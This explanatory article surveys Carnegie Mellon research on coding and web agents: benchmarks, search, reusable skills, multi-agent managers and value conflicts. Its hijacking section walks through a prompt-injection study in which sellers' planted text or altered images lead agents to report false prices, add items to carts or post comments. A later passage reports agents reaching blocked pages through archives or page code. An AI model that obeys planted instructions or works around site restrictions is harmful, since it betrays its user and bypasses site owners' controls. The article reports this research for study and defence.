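All these scores are now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it.

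### The case for putting people back in

The training methods above all aim to make agents better at working alone. In the 2026 position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that this is no longer the main obstacle to making them useful. Two of Fried's co-authors, Yuxiang Wei and Lingming Zhang, also worked with him on both *SWE-RL* and the self-play paper. They start from the premise that agents can now write plausible code for many tasks, but people struggle to explain what they want, control the work and judge the result. They name four aspects of this interaction and propose a way to measure each:

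- Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of the task matches what the user meant. An agent building a website might ask whether the user wants a dark or light design.
- Steerability is how well the agent responds when the user steps in. It should pause at important choices, so that the user doesn't have to accept or reject a finished product.
- Verifiability is how often a person's judgment of the work agrees with a correct assessment of it. A preview may help someone check a website more than a list of code changes would.
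- Adaptability is how much the agent improves over repeated sessions. If a developer corrects its style one week, it should remember the next.

Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-bench Verified, where agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions even when they solved the problem, which gives people more to check. They also cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but nearly half did not trust the output. Tests don't fully solve this, because if an agent writes both the code and the tests, the user still has to make sure the tests check for the right behavior.

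This is good evidence that the problems exist, but it doesn't show that the proposed research would fix them. The four measures are also untested. Some would be hard to apply, since they require a record of what the user intended.

In the paper, Wang and colleagues answer three arguments for continuing to focus on autonomy. One is that AI will soon take over programming, so collaboration is a temporary concern. They reply that someone will still have to decide what to build, and that the decision often depends on personal taste or on knowledge that only one person has. This seems right for software that serves particular people, though their reply doesn't show how much involvement those people will want.

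Wang and colleagues also disagree that researchers should improve capabilities first and leave interaction to product designers. They say that training that rewards only solo work won't produce good collaborators. They cite ChatGPT, which became much more useful than GPT-3 after OpenAI included human preferences in its training.

The last objection is that studies with skilled programmers are slow and expensive. The paper suggests collecting data from everyday use and training simulated users on developers' records from GitHub. It acknowledges that today's simulated users are too cooperative and too alike. Real users leave things unsaid and change their minds halfway through a task, and a simulator would have to reproduce this behavior.

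## What have his Carnegie Mellon studies found about web agents and AI safety?

Web agents failed at most everyday tasks in 2023, but by late 2026 the best ones could complete long jobs across several websites. Fried and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built three of the benchmarks used to measure this progress and also developed ways to improve agents. Their main safety study found that another user of a website could often hijack the agents of 2024. Extra components meant to catch an agent's mistakes sometimes made hijacking easier.

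### WebArena and VisualWebArena

Live websites are hard to use for fair tests because their contents change and many block automated visitors. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for developing software and a system for managing an online store. They chose these after sorting through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They filled the copies with data from real sites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a version of Wikipedia. Researchers can run the whole set on their own machines and reset it before each test.

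One of the 812 tasks is to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and save it in a software project. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, work out an efficient order and write the route into the right file. At each step it receives the contents of the current page, for example as a text outline in which every button and link has a number. It answers with an action such as `click [1582]`, and the site responds. At the end, a program checks the file's contents.

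The program doesn't check how the agent reached its result, since most tasks have many valid solutions. When the task is a question, the program checks for an exact answer or certain required words. If the wording could vary, a language model judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one.

The best agent in 2023, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at exploring and at recovering from mistakes.

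*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) added 910 tasks that require an agent to understand images. It reused the shop and the forum and added a classifieds site with 65,955 listings. In one task, the user supplies a photo of a man and asks the agent to find something like what he is wearing and add it to a wish list. To check the result, a program opens the wish list and asks an image model whether the product is a polo shirt and whether it is green. This check accepts any suitable shirt, but a mistake by the image model would make the score wrong. The best agent completed 16.4% of the tasks and people completed 88.7%.

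Agents have since almost caught up with people on WebArena. The top score on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* is 74.3%, achieved by WebTactix, which runs on the DeepSeek v3.2 model. Steel.dev sells browser services for agents and relies partly on developers to submit results. None of its top three WebArena entries is listed as using one of the newest leading models, so the best current systems may well score higher. The site doesn't rank agents on VisualWebArena. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a multimodal benchmark by another group that reuses the WebArena name.

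### Search and reusable skills

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets an agent try several actions at each step, whereas an ordinary agent commits to one. The language model proposes a few actions, and the system carries them out. A value function, which is another call to a language model, estimates how likely each resulting page is to lead to success. The search continues from the most promising page and backtracks if another path starts to look better.

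With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%, and on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. But it requires many more model calls per task, and to backtrack, the system has to reset the site and repeat its earlier steps. This works on a copy of a shopping site, but an agent can't always undo an order on a real one. Backtracking also had drawbacks in Fried's 2018 navigation system.

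In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), Zora Wang, Apurva Gandhi, Neubig and Fried tried to reduce the number of actions an agent needs to take. When an agent succeeds at a task, a language model picks out steps that might be useful again and turns them into a short program, such as one that searches a shop for a product. The agent then repeats the task using the program, and the system keeps the program only if the agent succeeds again. From then on, the agent can do all those steps with a single action.

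On WebArena, agents with these skills succeeded 23.5% more often, in relative terms, than the same agents without them. They beat agents that saved their skills as written notes by 11.3%, and used 10.7% to 15.3% fewer steps than the comparison agents. But writing and testing the programs takes extra computation, and the programs can stop working when a site changes. Lu, Xu and colleagues make the same point in *Webwright*, a Microsoft project whose agents also turn web tasks into reusable scripts. They add that very short scripts save little work and very long ones are useful only for the task they came from.

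### How another user can hijack an agent

An agent that reads a web page also reads whatever strangers have posted there. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied whether an attacker could use such posts to take control of the agent. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks based on VisualWebArena, each pairing a user's normal request with an attacker's conflicting goal.

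The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller. They can add one piece of text to their own listing, or alter one of their own images so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The image takes up less than 5% of the page. The attacker can't change the user's request, the agent's instructions, the design of the site or other people's listings. They might try to make the agent report a false price, put a product in the cart or leave a comment.

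Altered images succeeded up to 67% of the time against an agent based on GPT-4V, and 31% against one based on GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o did better because it was trained to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. Planted text worked against GPT-4o 40% of the time, even though the agent could see from the page's images that the text was wrong.

These figures don't show how often an attack would succeed in everyday use. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete when nobody interfered, and they started each test on a page that contained the attacker's material. In practice, an agent might never visit that page.

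Wu and colleagues drew each agent as a graph to find out where it was weak. The points are components, such as a captioner that describes images and a main model that chooses actions, and the arrows are the information that passes between them. Each arrow's weight is the success rate the attacker would have if no later component blocked the attack.

Suppose the captioner passes on the attacker's message in 80% of runs, and the main model follows it in half of those runs. The arrow leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8 and the one leaving the main model has a weight of 0.4, so the main model has halved the risk. In the GPT-4o agent, the weights were 0.92 and 0.31. The captioner offered almost no protection, while the main model stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that reached it.

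The researchers then looked at two methods that improve agents by using more computation on each task. In one, an evaluator reviews the agent's work and can send it back with comments for a second attempt. The other is tree search. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against GPT-4o agents.

| What the attacker could influence | With evaluator (%) | With tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|
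| Main model, with no added component | 31 | 31 |
| Main model only | 25 | 26 |
| Main model and added component | 36 | 38 |
| Added component only | 8 | 8 |

An evaluator or value function made the agent safer when the attacker couldn't reach it, because it rejected some of the bad actions. When the attacker could reach it too, the agent was less safe than without it. With only 200 tasks, chance could account for some of these five-to-seven-point gaps, but both methods show the same pattern. The last row is harder to dismiss because the added component misled the main model in 8% of runs even though the main model received nothing from the attacker.

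Warning the model about suspicious instructions didn't protect it, and having another model paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the attacks' success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Asking the main model to describe every image separately, and to trust its own description over the captioner's, stopped nearly all of the original attacks but required many more model calls, since most of the pages had over ten images. An attacker could also target this step directly, which the researchers calculated might succeed up to 38% of the time.

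GPT-4V and GPT-4o are now old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The reasoning about components is more likely to still apply, since it doesn't depend on a particular model. Any component that reads a stranger's content and influences the agent's decisions gives an attacker another way to manipulate the agent. Wu and colleagues recommended writing new attacks as agents and defenses improve.

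### Odysseys and longer tasks

By 2026, leading models scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks of short tasks on one site. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses longer requests on the live web. One request is for a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York, with each surgeon's official profile open in its own tab and a summary of which hospitals appear most often.

The project began with 248 people who labeled tasks in their own browsing histories. The researchers kept 696 of these tasks and used GPT-5.4 to combine related ones into 90 longer tasks. They wrote another 30 themselves, based on things they had wanted to do. GPT-5.4 generated the remaining 80 from examples, and people reviewed them. Real browsing inspired the benchmark, but a large part of it relies on a language model's predictions of what people want.

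Live sites keep changing, so the researchers couldn't check results with fixed programs as they had for WebArena. Instead, they gave each task a rubric of about six requirements on average and had a language model check each requirement against the agent's actions and screenshots. An agent succeeds only if it meets them all. On 120 runs, the rubric method's agreement with human graders was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An earlier method that gave each run one overall verdict scored 0.51.

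Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result at release, completing 44.5% of the tasks. It completed 97.8% of the easy ones but only 11.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% overall. Opus often kept gathering information until it ran out of steps, without writing the document the user had asked for, while GPT-5.4 sometimes made a sensible plan and then stopped. A full run of 100 steps took Opus about 30 minutes and cost around $2.50.

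Some of the agents' workarounds matter for safety. When sites refused access, Opus sometimes fetched old copies of the pages from the Wayback Machine, an internet archive. GPT-5.4 read the underlying code of pages that didn't load properly. Both were trying to do what the user had asked, but Jang and colleagues warn that agents could use the same tricks to get around restrictions, and say developers should add safeguards.

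The score of 44.5% is well out of date, although Jang and colleagues still show it on the project's homepage. Webwright soon reached 60.1% using GPT-5.4. In October 2026, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues) reported 77.5% with GPT-5.4 and 88.0% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the hard tasks. Lawrence Jang, one of two lead authors on Odysseys, also co-wrote *CUAWright*.

Changing the software around GPT-5.4 raised its score from 33.5% to 77.5%. In the original tests, the model looked at a screenshot and chose where to click or what to type. In CUAWright, it writes commands and small programs to control the browser, saves notes in files and takes a screenshot only when it needs one. This fits with what Wang, Gandhi, Neubig and Fried had found about turning web actions into programs. The low early scores on Odysseys therefore partly reflected a clumsy way of using a browser.

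### A manager for several agents

In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried split long tasks among several agents. A language model acting as the manager breaks the request into smaller jobs and arranges them in a graph that shows which jobs depend on others. Up to four agents then work at once, each on its own virtual computer.

For example, one task is to look up five restaurants in Hong Kong and enter their details in a spreadsheet. The manager creates five searches and a sixth job that fills in the spreadsheet once the searches are done. After each job, the manager looks at the result and can add, change or cancel others. If a travel site blocks one agent, the manager can send another to a different site. It also passes files from one job to the next.

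The researchers used a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, for the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager. They compared this setup with a single Qwen agent on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Success, one agent (%) | Success, with manager (%) | Median time, one agent (min) | Median time, with manager (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 43.8 | 48.5 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web tasks) | 52.2 | 55.6 | 18.5 | 33.6 |
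| WebTailBench-v2 (varied web tasks) | 20.8 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys (long web tasks) | 8.5 | 34.0 | 162.4 | 110.3 |

The gains were largest on Odysseys because many of its tasks contain searches that can run in parallel. Tasks whose steps have to happen in order gained less, and the manager's own calls often made them slower. Letting the manager revise its plan also helped. In a test of a smaller model on 36 desktop tasks, the success rate was 27.8% when the manager could only make an initial plan and 58.3% when it could make up to ten changes.

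Most of the gain came from dividing up the work rather than from the guidance of Opus, a much stronger model. Qwen still completed 32.0% of the Odysseys tasks when it managed copies of itself.

The strongest models may not need this help. Opus had scored 44.5% on Odysseys by itself, and CUAWright later did much better with a single agent. When its developers added one agent to plan and another to check the work, partial-credit scores on a set of long desktop tasks fell slightly, from 63.2% to 60.4% with GPT-5.5 and from 67.9% to 67.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They didn't test a team of agents working in parallel, so this doesn't rule out Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried's approach.

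A manager agent may also create the kind of weakness that Wu and colleagues described, because it reads reports and screenshots from agents that visit untrusted pages, then writes instructions for the others. An attacker who misled one agent might influence the whole team. The multi-agent experiments measured success, time and cost with no attacker present.

### Conflicting values

Even without an attacker, an assistant sometimes has to choose between values its developers want it to respect. If an adult asks for help with a plan that is legal but dangerous to themselves, the assistant must weigh their freedom to decide against the aim of avoiding harm. Fried studied such choices with his student Andy Liu, Mona Diab and others in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2026 ICLR paper.

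Their method, ConflictScope, starts with a list of values and uses a language model to write situations in which two of them conflict. It tests the assistant both by having it pick from a set of possible actions and by having it reply freely to a language model playing the user. The researchers work out which value each answer favored and use the results to rank the values.

The two tests gave different rankings. In multiple-choice questions, models put more weight on protective values such as avoiding harm. When they wrote their own replies, they shifted toward personal values such as the user's autonomy. A multiple-choice test could make an assistant look more cautious than it is in conversation. Instructions that listed priorities in a detailed order brought the models' behavior 14% closer to the intended ranking, which is useful but far from full control. Language models wrote the situations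 and played the users, so real conversations might produce different results.

Fried has no widely reported position on catastrophic AI risk, regulation or pausing AI development, and his co-authored papers are not evidence of one.
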